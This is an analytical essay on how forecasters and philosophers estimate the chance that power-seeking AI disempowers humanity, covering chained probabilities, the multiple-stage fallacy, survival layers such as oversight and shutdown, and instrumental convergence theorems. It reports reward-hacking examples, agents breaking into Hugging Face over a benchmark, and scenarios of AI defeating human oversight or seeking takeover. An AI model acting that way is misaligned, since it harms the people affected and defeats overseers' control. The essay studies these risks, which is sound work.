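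Garfinkel and Thorstad gave the two lowest answers to premise 3, and both had doubts about instrumental convergence. Garfinkel was skeptical of the thesis as Carlsmith stated it and thought it might be easy in practice to select for AI systems that don't seek power. Thorstad wanted a more positive argument for the thesis. Even with Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3 instead of 0.1%, Thorstad's total would be only about 0.009%, mainly because Thorstad was so skeptical that people would lose power permanently.

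Using a chain could still lower everyone's total, including the high ones. Of the reviewers who answered all six questions, only Kokotajlo gave a total far from the product of his answers. He was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, and his total of 65% is about one and a half times that product. The others appear to have multiplied their answers, so we can't learn from their totals what they would have estimated without the chain.

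In *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), Aschenbrenner also told the reviewers to read the report, which contained Carlsmith's own probabilities, before answering. Aschenbrenner gave the same numbers as Carlsmith for premises 2, 3 and 4, and four reviewers gave Carlsmith's exact figure of 80% for premise 2. They may have agreed with him, or had no strong view and borrowed his. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland suspected that the way Carlsmith had divided up the risk might bias both Carlsmith and the reviewers towards low estimates.

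### The Good Judgment exercise

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Open Philanthropy funded the forecasting company Good Judgment to have 21 of them answer nearly the same survey as the reviewers. Good Judgment classed ten as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. They worked alone in September 2022, then discussed the questions on a platform where other superforecasters joined in. Good Judgment reopened the questions for a last update in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2023) discusses the final figures, which are the medians of everyone's latest forecasts.

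| By 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | 21 superforecasters alone, 2022 | Final medians, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
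| Product of the column | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters' final overall estimate was 1%, a fifth of Carlsmith's. Their medians for premises 1 to 3 multiply to 42%, twice his 21%, but their medians for premises 4 to 6 multiply to 0.5%, against his 25%. A reluctance to give extreme numbers can't explain why the second product is so low, because it would have raised their 5% for premise 5, which lowered the product most. Carlsmith also points out that premise 6 is largely an ethical question, on which a good forecasting record gives less reason to defer to them.

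The overall estimate of 1% is five times the product of the final medians. This doesn't prove that chaining lowers the answer, because when the 21 forecasters were working alone, the product was three times higher than the median total. The product of the medians can differ from the median of each person's own product. Suppose three people give two premises 60% and 40%, 40% and 60%, and 10% and 10%. The median for each premise is 40%, and 40% of 40% is 16%, but two of the three people would get 24%, so the median of their products is 24%. With other answers, the product of the medians can be too high instead of too low.

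A better test is to compare each forecaster's total with the product of that person's own six answers. Good Judgment added a survey question asking whether this product differed much from the probability the forecaster would have given directly, and in which direction. Carlsmith doesn't summarize the replies, but he published the individual numbers. Most of the 21 totals match the products, apart from rounding.

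Two forecasters gave totals far higher than the product of their six answers. One gave 5% when the product was 0.007%, and the other gave 15% when it was 0.4%. Each total is identical to the forecaster's answer for premise 5. They may have answered that question with the probability that events would get that far at all, not the probability given premises 1 to 4. If so, multiplying their answers would understate their real views by factors of about 700 and 37. That would be a much cruder mistake than the one Yudkowsky suspected Silver of making, but it would show that even very good forecasters can have trouble with a chain of conditional questions.

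Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters about the risk more directly. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and a 6% chance that, if it arrives by then, losing control of it would drive humanity extinct or drastically curtail its potential by 2200. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%, more than double the 1% from the six-premise survey.

This comparison gives Soares only weak evidence that the chain lowered the forecasters' estimate, partly because the direct question covers another 130 years. If all of the 1% came from worlds with AGI by 2070, the risk in those worlds would be 2.5% by 2070 and 6% by 2200. Someone could consistently believe both figures if they expected more than half of the danger to come after 2070. The definitions also differ, since the same people thought APS systems were twice as likely as AGI by 2070. Carlsmith says the two forecasts are technically compatible but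 wonders whether the definitions differ enough to justify such a large gap.

Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' estimates. The written arguments he had read hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their raw numbers on such long-term questions. He had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower estimates than his. He acknowledged, though, that the lower numbers should make him less confident if higher ones would have made him more confident.

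### Whether the answers move together

A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong argues that chained estimates do tend to be too low, mainly because of poor conditioning, and that people wrongly blame the routes a chain leaves out. Five premises can be true or false in 32 combinations, so in theory a chain leaves out many routes, but the author thinks most of them are unlikely for Carlsmith's premises. The exception is premise 3, because people might lose control to a large network of AI systems that are each aligned.

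To illustrate this, the author converted the reviewers' probabilities to a logarithmic scale and calculated the correlation between their answers for each pair of premises. Of the 15 correlations, 13 were positive, so reviewers who were more pessimistic about one premise were usually more pessimistic about the other. If each sign were a fair coin flip, the chance of getting at most two negative correlations would be 0.4%.

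As the author concedes, the 15 signs aren't independent, because they all come from the same people, and there were only about ten of them. The author left out the anonymous computer scientist and had to spread Soares's two combined answers over five premises. The author says to trust the significance test "almost not at all" and is 75% confident that the post's claims are largely correct.

Thorstad's tiny numbers could also have strongly affected the correlation between answers for premises 3 and 5. Among the ten reviewers who answered both separately, that correlation is about 0.9 on the logarithmic scale. Without Thorstad it is about 0.7, which is still strong, though with nine people it could be partly chance.

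The post suggests two reasons why people estimate conditional probabilities badly. The first is that a single habit of thought can affect several premises. Someone who expects sudden jumps in technology will probably think both that alignment is hard and that a rogue AI could take over quickly. If you assume for the sake of argument that alignment is hard, you can easily change that one belief without changing the habit of thought that led to it.

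The other reason is that an opponent who keeps being right deserves more trust, even if you never learn how they do it. Someone who has lost money betting against the market on Microsoft, then Walmart, then Pfizer should hesitate before betting against it on Boeing, even if their reasons for each bet were unrelated. Similarly, if an opponent turns out to be right about several premises, you should trust them more on the next. Carlsmith suggested that the main thing linking the premises may be whose judgment to trust.

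The correlation between reviewers doesn't show that any of them made this mistake. Even if each had conditioned perfectly, the pessimists would still have given higher numbers than the optimists at every premise. The correlation matters more to a reader who doesn't know which reviewer to believe. A reader who thinks Garfinkel and Kokotajlo are equally likely to be right would get 7.7% by averaging their answers to each premise and multiplying the averages, but 22% by multiplying each reviewer's answers first and then averaging the two products.

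The 22% is correct. As with Trump's stages, each of the first five premises that comes true is evidence for Kokotajlo's view, because he gave each of them a higher probability. If all five come true, his view should get about 99% of the weight, and the probability of the last premise should be close to his.

### Combining 42 people's answers

The difference between multiplying first and averaging first is also central to a simulation by the health economist Bates (2022). For *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates surveyed 42 readers of the EA Forum, LessWrong and the blog Astral Codex Ten. The questions were close to Carlsmith's premises, but Bates assumed that somebody builds AGI, dropped the 2070 deadline, and added a question about whether people would deliberately use AGI for something catastrophic.

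Bates then built 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each one, Bates drew every probability in the chain from a separately chosen random respondent and multiplied them together. About half of the forecasts were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or higher. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and gave 1.6% as the best single summary.

The mechanism is real. One very low probability can make a whole product tiny, and no later factor can make up for it. But the 1.6% depends on two choices about how to combine the answers. The numbers in this table are all from the same survey:

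| | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each person's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed between people | 9.65% | 1.6% |

The geometric mean of odds converts each probability to odds, averages the logarithms and converts the result back to a probability. It gives a lot of weight to probabilities close to zero. Some evidence suggests that it works well for pooling several people's forecasts of the same event. But if the artificial forecasts describe different worlds we might be living in, as Bates's conclusion assumes, the ordinary average is the right one. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, the overall risk is 25%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 9%.

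Mixing answers from different people removes any correlation among each person's answers. An artificial forecast can combine an optimist's view of alignment with a pessimist's view of whether a rogue AI would win, and one optimistic answer is enough to keep the product low. Keeping each person's answers together raises the ordinary average from 9.65% to 17.3%. Bates called correlation the strongest objection to the method, but considered an error of this size tolerable when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude.

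Extreme answers affect the result even more. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question raised it from 1.6% to about 7%, so a few people who thought particular steps very unlikely account for much of the low result. We can't tell from the survey whether they were right.

Bates also asked everyone to estimate the total directly, which gives another test of chaining. The direct estimates averaged 23.2%, while multiplying the group's average answers gave 18.7%. Among the 14 respondents who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Bates thought these matched fairly well, but multiplying lowered the estimate by a fifth to a quarter, which is the direction Soares would predict.

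That comparison multiplies the geometric mean answers to each question. Multiplying each respondent's answers first and then taking the geometric mean of the products gives the 2.3% in the table, a tenth of the direct figure. Products near zero pull a geometric mean down sharply, so the gap for a typical respondent may be much smaller.

These gaps don't show which estimate is wrong. Bar-Hillel's subjects overestimated the probability of conjunctions when judging them as a whole, so a direct estimate of 39% could be too high as easily as a chained estimate of 30% could be too low. The choice of respondents may matter more than either method. One of Bates's readers pointed out that in a 2021 survey by Rob Bensinger, all 44 people working on long-term AI risk gave estimates above 1.6%.

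### Checking against outcomes

Nobody can yet compare forecasts of a catastrophe by 2070 with the outcome, so the nearest substitute for finding out whose forecasts are biased is to check the forecasters' accuracy on other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts that 169 superforecasters and subject experts had made in 2022. On the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate.

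The superforecasters and experts in that tournament disagreed strongly about the chance of human extinction, so equal accuracy gives no reason to prefer either group's long-term estimates. The 38 questions were also very different from Carlsmith's. According to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, they covered short-term matters such as renewable energy, carbon capture and AI benchmark scores. Predicting a benchmark score accurately is weak evidence that someone can estimate the chance of permanent disempowerment given a trillion dollars of damage.

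Carlsmith's first premise, that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, could be settled long before then. That wouldn't reveal whose estimate of the total risk was biased, because two reviewers who both thought the premise likely disagreed widely about catastrophe. The anonymous computer scientist gave the premise a probability above 99% and catastrophe less than 0.001%. Soares gave the premise 85% and catastrophe more than 77%.

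## Two later estimates: four ways to survive and five stages to catastrophe

Carlsmith's chain lists things that must happen for AI to cause a catastrophe. A chain can also list the safeguards that would all have to fail. The argument is still conjunctive, but the forecaster now has to think about what would prevent a catastrophe. Two sets of estimates made this way range from 0.01% to 66%, so a conjunctive argument doesn't have to produce a low estimate of risk.

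### Four layers of safety

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false. The three philosophers describe two main ways for each to fail, which they call survival stories:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
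- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but destroying us would not serve their goals.
- Oversight: some of these systems would destroy us, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

Any one of the four is enough. On Soares's list of survival conditions, by contrast, failing a single condition can be fatal.

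Cappelen and colleagues compare their calculation to tossing up to four biased coins. If the first lands heads, humanity survives. If it lands tails, humanity tosses the second, and so on, and four tails mean destruction. Each probability therefore assumes that the earlier layers have failed. They work through the numbers of five imaginary people:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
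| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The alignment fan's estimate of the risk is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 21.6%. The pessimist gives each of the four layers nine times the strong optimist's chance of failing, so the pessimist's estimate of the overall risk is 9⁴ = 6,561 times as high.

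Destruction here covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and people losing the ability to make meaningful choices. It doesn't cover AI systems taking over government while leaving people a good deal of personal freedom. Carlsmith's fifth premise would count that outcome as humanity losing power, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable.

This chain multiplies the chances that each safeguard fails, so doubting the safeguards raises the estimated risk, as doubting Soares's survival conditions did. Someone who distrusts all speculative claims about the future will get a low estimate from Carlsmith's premises but one near the pessimist's 66% from the four survival stories. Cappelen and colleagues want this effect, because they think people who dismiss the risk should have to explain how humanity will survive. But the difference between the two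 estimates shows only that general skepticism is a poor guide to the risk.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". If you think there is at most an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus saves us, that leaves at least a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the total risk no higher than 5%, you then need to be at least 75% sure that alignment or oversight will work. They describe this as quite a strong attitude. However, giving each of those two layers a 50% chance is hardly a strong attitude, and it already makes the chance that at least one works 75%.

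The 5% floor also depends on the number of layers. The moderate optimist's 6.25% is 1 in 2^4, the same formula that Soares used against Carlsmith, and a fifth layer at 50% would lower it to 3.1%. Cappelen and colleagues allow for other survival stories but see no reason to think they would justify the strong optimist's figure. That seems right, since 3.1% is still about 300 times that figure. But the 5% floor has to depend on their arguments against the individual layers.

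### Why the layers might fail

Much of that case depends on the time frame, which is a few thousand years. Obstacles that slow AI research for a few decades don't count as a technical plateau. A ban has to last too. To pass one, governments first have to agree that AI is extremely dangerous and resist a race in which each developer keeps the rewards but shares the risk with everyone else.

Cappelen and colleagues think an accident could bring about a ban. Small accidents are likely but won't persuade many people, while an accident that killed half of humanity would persuade almost everyone but is much less likely. They point out that reactions to disasters have helped to end the use of airships and hold back nuclear power, but no such reaction has shaped a technology for a thousand years.

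The long time frame hurts oversight most. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing fatally each year, independently, the chance of at least one fatal failure in a thousand years would be 63%. Every safety technique relies on something fallible, such as a human operator or an off switch, so Cappelen and colleagues expect small risks to remain and accumulate. Oversight is a single item in their chain, but its failure is a disjunction, because a fatal failure in any one period is enough.

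An optimist can answer that safety technology will also improve, perhaps with the help of AI. If the yearly risk fell fast enough, the total could stay small forever. Cappelen and colleagues reply that new capabilities will repeatedly get ahead of the safeguards for a while, and that researchers with safe systems will use the extra safety to build more powerful ones. Neither side has evidence about thousands of years of AI development, so this layer's probability is mostly a guess.

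They also describe the challenges to the different layers as structurally independent, but later concede that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap, because AI systems in conflict with people would be harder both to align and to control. Such overlap raises the risk. For example, if there are even odds of an easy world, where each layer works with probability 80%, and a hard world, where each works with probability 20%, the moderate optimist's estimate rises from 6.25% to 0.5 × 0.2⁴ + 0.5 × 0.8⁴, or about 21%.

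One layer's success can also make another more likely to fail. In one of their scenarios, safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If early oversight often has this effect, the absence of a ban may partly indicate that oversight has been working, which would weaken or even reverse the dependence between those two layers.

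### Conflict without destruction

In *Defending Alignment*, a published commentary, Svarc praises the taxonomy but argues that Cappelen and colleagues haven't raised a serious challenge to the alignment story. Cappelen and colleagues expect companies to build AI workers that promote some people's interests over others', and infer that these systems will come into significant conflict with humans. Svarc replies that nation-states also pursue long-term goals and fight each other, but that this alone doesn't show that a very powerful one would destroy humanity. One would also want to know how the conflict would lead to destruction, for example through nuclear weapons and the psychology of the people in charge of them.

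Cappelen and colleagues also appeal to instrumental convergence. Svarc answers that even if many AI systems seek power, we can't infer from the thesis how much they will seek or what they would give up to get it. Parents need some money and influence to look after their children, but it doesn't follow that more is always worth having. To get from this thesis to catastrophe, Cappelen and colleagues would need what Svarc calls Instrumental Power Risk, the claim that for a wide range of plausible goals, an AI's best chance of getting what it wants overall is to pursue power even if that destroys humanity. This claim is close to strong convergence, but the thesis they borrow from Bostrom is only weak convergence.

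Their further reason is that AI systems will compete with people for scarce resources and resist human control. Svarc points out that more capable systems may also have more varied goals, perhaps including deference to people or a dislike of violence. This is speculative, as Svarc admits, but so is the opposite view.

The evidence they cite is thin as well. They doubt that developers can make AI safe with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and developers adjust the model towards the ones people prefer. They mention a Google DeepMind spreadsheet of almost 100 alignment failures, but Svarc notes that half of the examples are older than RLHF. They also cite a paper on systems that learn the wrong goal, and one of its examples is a model that asks an unnecessary question before doing a sum.

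Svarc claims only that Cappelen and colleagues haven't shown 90% confidence in alignment to be unreasonable, not that alignment will work. Putting 90% in the alignment column for everyone would lower the pessimist's risk from 66% to 7% and the alignment fan's from 22% to 4%. When catastrophe requires every safeguard to fail, someone defending a high estimate has to show that each safeguard is weak, because one good safeguard is enough to keep the risk low.

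### Five stages and a 2.6% risk

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *IABIED Book Review*, they argue that creating superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in the near future would almost certainly cause human extinction. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, thought this much too confident and answered with an estimate in five stages. At each stage something might prevent the catastrophe, and each probability assumes that nothing earlier has.

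| What might prevent the catastrophe | Chance that it does | Risk that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Enough ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 27% |
| More sophisticated alignment methods work | 70% | 8.1% |
| People shut AI down after a near miss | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Adelstein uses the same kind of chain as Cappelen and colleagues, but with two layers for alignment. Adelstein considers even 2.6% an appalling risk, higher than a person's chance of dying in a car accident.

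He also uses the five stages to argue against near-certainty. If things had a 90% chance of going wrong at each stage, the total risk would be 59%, and at 80% it would be about 33%. To reach 95%, a pessimist has to average 99% per stage. A near-certain forecast therefore needs strong evidence at every stage, though the calculation doesn't show that such evidence is missing.

Adelstein expected to be accused of the multiple-stage fallacy. He agreed that the mistake is real but said that people also make the opposite one, forgetting to multiply when an argument has many steps. He added that he had explicitly assumed that the earlier safeguards failed. He thought Trump's case was different because a candidate who gets through the first three stages will very probably get through the rest, whereas even if AI systems are misaligned and nobody has had a warning, it is far from guaranteed that everyone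 dies.

This is a reasonable answer to the charge that he used the wrong rule. Whether he applied the rule well depends on his reasons for each number. The host of the podcast Doom Debates also raised the fallacy with him in *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026).

### What Harms found in the stages

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* and accused Adelstein of all three faults that Yudkowsky had listed. Adelstein had written that taking an outside view of each step, which means judging it from general experience instead of its details, leaves a lot of uncertainty. Harms thinks this misuses the outside view. Suppose someone considers each of the next hundred years separately and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each, because 99% feels reasonable for a distant year like 2093. The total risk is then 63%. But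 by 2093 humanity would already have survived for decades, which should affect the estimate. Cappelen and colleagues risk the same mistake, because they add up small risks over a much longer period.

Harms's best point is about the two alignment stages. Ordinary training has already failed by the third stage, yet Adelstein's reasons for optimism there include steering AI systems with reinforcement learning and training them in many environments, which are largely the methods that failed. Harms suggests merging the two stages into one with a 91% chance of success, since 1 − 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.91. The merger leaves the 2.6% estimate unchanged but shows that Adelstein is 91% sure somebody will solve alignment in time and that the solution will reach every system that matters. If the third stage's chance of success were 30% instead of 70%, the total would be 6%.

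A commenter objected that Harms had spent too much effort attacking RLHF, when Adelstein had probably used the term for current alignment methods in general. Harms agreed that the argument had been too narrow. But the broader reading makes the double counting worse, because if the second stage covers all of today's methods, the third can cover only methods that people have yet to invent or apply.

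Harms then divides the fourth stage into five steps. The AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, band together against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. Harms quotes Adelstein's own arithmetic, that five steps at 80% each give about one in three, and concludes that 60% looks far too confident.

This is the same technique that Harms criticizes elsewhere in the reply. The five steps are not independent, because an AI that does something frightening enough will be easier to notice and will give people a stronger reason to cooperate. An average of 90% per step would bring the result back to 59%, almost exactly Adelstein's number. Even if Harms is right about one in three, the total risk rises only to about 4%.

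Harms also lists routes to catastrophe that the stages leave out. A single power-seeking system might hold humanity hostage even if most systems are aligned, people might gradually lose control through economic competition, and somebody might misuse an obedient AI. Adelstein had covered misuse separately and gave it about 8%, three times the 2.6% from his chain. The 2.6% is therefore not an estimate of the total risk from AI, although most misuse falls outside the question of whether AI systems seek power of their own accord.

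Harms would replace the five stages with two: people might not build superintelligence, perhaps because of a warning, and if they do build it, things might be fine. On Adelstein's numbers, the risk once somebody has built it is 2.9%. Harms thinks that anyone whose estimate is below 5% is overconfident or uninformed.

Part of Adelstein's optimism comes from expecting people to shut dangerous AI down. Harms says this shouldn't count against the book, which claims that superintelligence is deadly, not that people are bound to build it. If people build it and never shut it down, Adelstein's other numbers give a risk of 0.09 × 0.80, or 7.2%. This is the fairest figure to compare with the book's near-certainty, and it is still far lower, mostly because Adelstein puts the chance of solving alignment at 91%. If that chance were 50%, the risk would be 40%.

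Whether the 91% is plausible depends partly on how good an AI has to be. Harms argues that real alignment means acting on sound principles even when people want something else, and that writing down such principles requires hard moral philosophy. The commenter replied that an AI only has to act well in its role and avoid irreversible mistakes, which it can do without having solved ethics. Harms accepted that perfection isn't necessary but wanted a higher standard for AI than for people, because an AI may end up with far more power. Cappelen and colleagues require less than either, since they think survival requires only that AI systems have no reason to destroy us.

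### Two dozen changes at once

Pessimists can also make survival look unlikely by dividing it into too many steps. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy?* makes this charge in a dialogue between two invented characters, Doomimir and Simplicia. Doomimir believes that most AI systems that seem aligned while weaker than people will turn on us once they are stronger and nobody can correct them. He expects this whether the transition takes a day or a decade.

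Simplicia thinks good behavior might carry over if developers test and correct their systems thoroughly beforehand, much as engineers on land can build machines that work in the air or under water. Doomimir asks her to suppose that two dozen things change between the two periods. He argues that even if researchers prepare for three-quarters of them, some of their solutions will fail on the first try, and nobody will have foreseen the remaining problems.

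Simplicia asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose the right probability for some claim is 90%, and someone who wants to make it look unlikely divides it into 24 parts that must all be true. A reader who gives each part 95% and treats them as independent gets 0.95²⁴, or about 29%. To get back to 90%, the reader would have to give each part 99.6%, which sounds absurdly confident. She takes this as a sign that the parts aren't independent and that the division was bad. If the claim is that AI stays safe, the mistake makes catastrophe look likely, as the reverse multiple-stage fallacy does.

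She compares Doomimir's argument to a proof that AI can never make pictures people enjoy. In that proof, a program would have to learn what hands look like, what birds look like, which colors go together and so on, and would surely get one of them wrong. Image generators exist anyway, because a program that learns well from examples gets better at all of these things together.

The comparison supports Simplicia's point about independence but not her hope of success on the first try. Early image generators made plenty of mistakes, which developers could fix over many versions because a badly drawn hand does no harm. Doomimir worries about a transition after which nobody can make corrections. But he doesn't answer Simplicia's question except to call it stupid, and she turns to the audience for help.

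One reader defended multiplication and repeated Yudkowsky's points about optional stages and poor conditioning. Another suggested that the changes might not be separate, because when training corrects a neural network on one example, it also shifts the network's behavior on similar examples. Language models also get most of their abilities by imitating people, so they pick up a good deal of human restraint too. But the same reader thought imitation limits them to roughly human ability, and Doomimir's argument is about what happens beyond that point.

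A model like the one for Soares's survival conditions, with good generalization as the common cause instead of competence, gives a very different result from Simplicia's 29%. Suppose there is a 75% chance that good behavior generalizes, in which case the AI copes with each change with probability 99.9%. Otherwise it copes with each with probability 80%. Averaged over the two cases, each change has a 95% chance of going well, as in Simplicia's example. But the chance that all 24 go well is

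0.75 × 0.999²⁴ + 0.25 × 0.80²⁴ ≈ 73%,

and almost all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that good behavior doesn't generalize.

Simplicia can't take too much comfort from this, because a shared cause makes failures informative too. In the model, a single change that goes badly would lower the chance that good behavior generalizes, from 75% to about 1.5%. The reader who defended multiplication made a similar point about developers. If a team keeps discovering problems only after they occur, we should expect it to miss the next one, even if it has fixed all the earlier ones. A team that has prevented every problem while little was at stake deserves somewhat more trust when the stakes are high. How much more depends on how well the behavior of weak systems predicts the behavior of strong ones, and Doomimir thinks it predicts very little.

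## Whether a weak tendency to seek power is enough when there are many AI systems

Svarc complains that Cappelen and colleagues argue for weak convergence when they need something close to strong convergence. Thorstad makes a similar complaint about Carlsmith's six premises. One reply is that the world will contain many AI systems, so even if each is very unlikely to seek power, at least one probably will.

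### The convergence claim that Thorstad thinks the argument needs

Thorstad divides instrumental convergence into three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, or strong convergence: such agents would be likely to pursue those things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

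Bostrom argues that because power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals (Goal Realization), many agents are likely to pursue it (Goal Pursuit). Thorstad objects that agents have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad in many ways, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter to Thorstad too. Even if Goal Pursuit is true, it doesn't establish how much power agents would want, as Svarc also objected.

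The usual informal argument for strong convergence is that people will deploy many misaligned systems, which would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad replies that "misaligned" is too broad a term. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. A dangerous system would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or want something else so much that it would disempower them anyway to get it.

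The standard examples of misalignment are much less extreme. One agent, rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad notes that such systems are very simple, whereas language models understand a good deal about morality. When Thorstad told GPT-4o to cure cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research, it refused for moral reasons.

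That refusal is weak evidence, since a system that did want to disempower people would have reason to hide it, as Thorstad acknowledges. Agents' actions are more informative. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI reported that its internal agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in connection with a cybersecurity benchmark. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR, which evaluates AI models, has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. Capable language models evidently sometimes pursue a goal in ways that harm other people. But breaking into a company over a benchmark is far from trying to disempower humanity.

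The formal case for convergence rests on theorems. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a class of simplified environments, most ways of assigning rewards favor keeping options open. In one example, an agent can shut down for good or enter one of two rooms, which allow further moves. Across all the ways of shuffling the rewards among the possible states, entering a room tends to be better than shutting down. Turner and colleagues conjectured that such agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

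Thorstad objects that an agent can avoid shutdown without seeking catastrophic power. It might keep its options open to save the whales, for example. He also objects that the result depends on treating shutdown as a single state. Suppose we replace shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. Dreamland now offers the most options, so by the same theorem most agents would tend to go there. Either replacing shutdown with Dreamland is an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless, or sensible agents don't count options this way.

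Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about a real agent's values by shuffling rewards. We can take someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her and swap those preferences on paper, but that doesn't mean the person could easily have turned out that way. Training may likewise make some values much more likely than others. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad argues that these models describe agents that are clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't do so.

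These objections show that strong convergence is unproven, not that it is false. Training could make dangerous values more or less probable. A reader could accept all of the objections and still give strong convergence a probability of 10% or 20%.

### What agents with random goals would do

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a perfectly rational superintelligence whose desires are chosen at random from all possible desires. Given any two acts in a single decision, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either one. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to get resources, even though the resources might help it calculate more digits.

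Gallow does find that random desires bias an agent towards acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve its current desires, and acts that lead to more choices later. None of these biases is the same as a tendency to seek power or even to stay alive. For example, the bias towards more choices can lead an agent to play Russian roulette rather than take a safe option that ends the game, if it would face the same choice again after surviving.

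An act can also be more likely than its alternatives without being likely. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth but is "mostly false".

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis. He measures power by which outcomes an agent can bring about and with what probabilities. If one option allows everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the option widens the possibilities in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept at least a small risk to get it.

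Most real choices involve trade-offs, however, and then agents may rank the same two options differently. An agent that is content with nearly every outcome wants the power to prevent the few terrible ones, while an agent that dislikes nearly every outcome wants the power to bring about the few good ones.

Gallow and Tarsney disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both find that agents with random goals tend to keep possibilities open, which Tarsney counts as a kind of power and Gallow doesn't. Neither shows that most agents would give up a lot to control the world. Tarsney leaves it to future work to calculate how often an agent would seek power when it would probably fail and failure would leave it much worse off. Neither assumes that real AI systems will have random goals.

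Their results still leave room for a high risk. Tarsney says even a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. Gallow proves that when an agent with random desires has *n* options and may care about which one it takes, it chooses any given option with a probability of at least 1 in 2^(*n*−1). With ten options, that is 1 in 512. If 1,000 such agents each had ten options, including taking over the world, and their desires were independent, the chance that at least one would choose takeover would be at least about 86%. Having many agents can therefore make an unlikely choice likely to occur at least once. The bound applies equally to harmless options, so it isn't evidence that agents are especially drawn to power.

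### A hundred systems at 1% each

Suppose there are 100 AI systems, and each has a 1% chance of seeking enough power to disempower humanity if it succeeded. If they are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63.4%.

Strong convergence is false in this example, because each system is 99% likely not to seek power. Yet the chance that at least one of the 100 systems will seek it is almost two in three. With 1,000 systems, a rate of 0.1% gives about the same chance. To keep the chance below 5% with 100 systems, each system's rate would have to be about 0.05% or lower.

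The premises of the risk argument require only a weak tendency to seek power, not the strong convergence that Thorstad insists on. Carlsmith's fourth premise is about *some* systems seeking power, as is the corresponding premise in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023).

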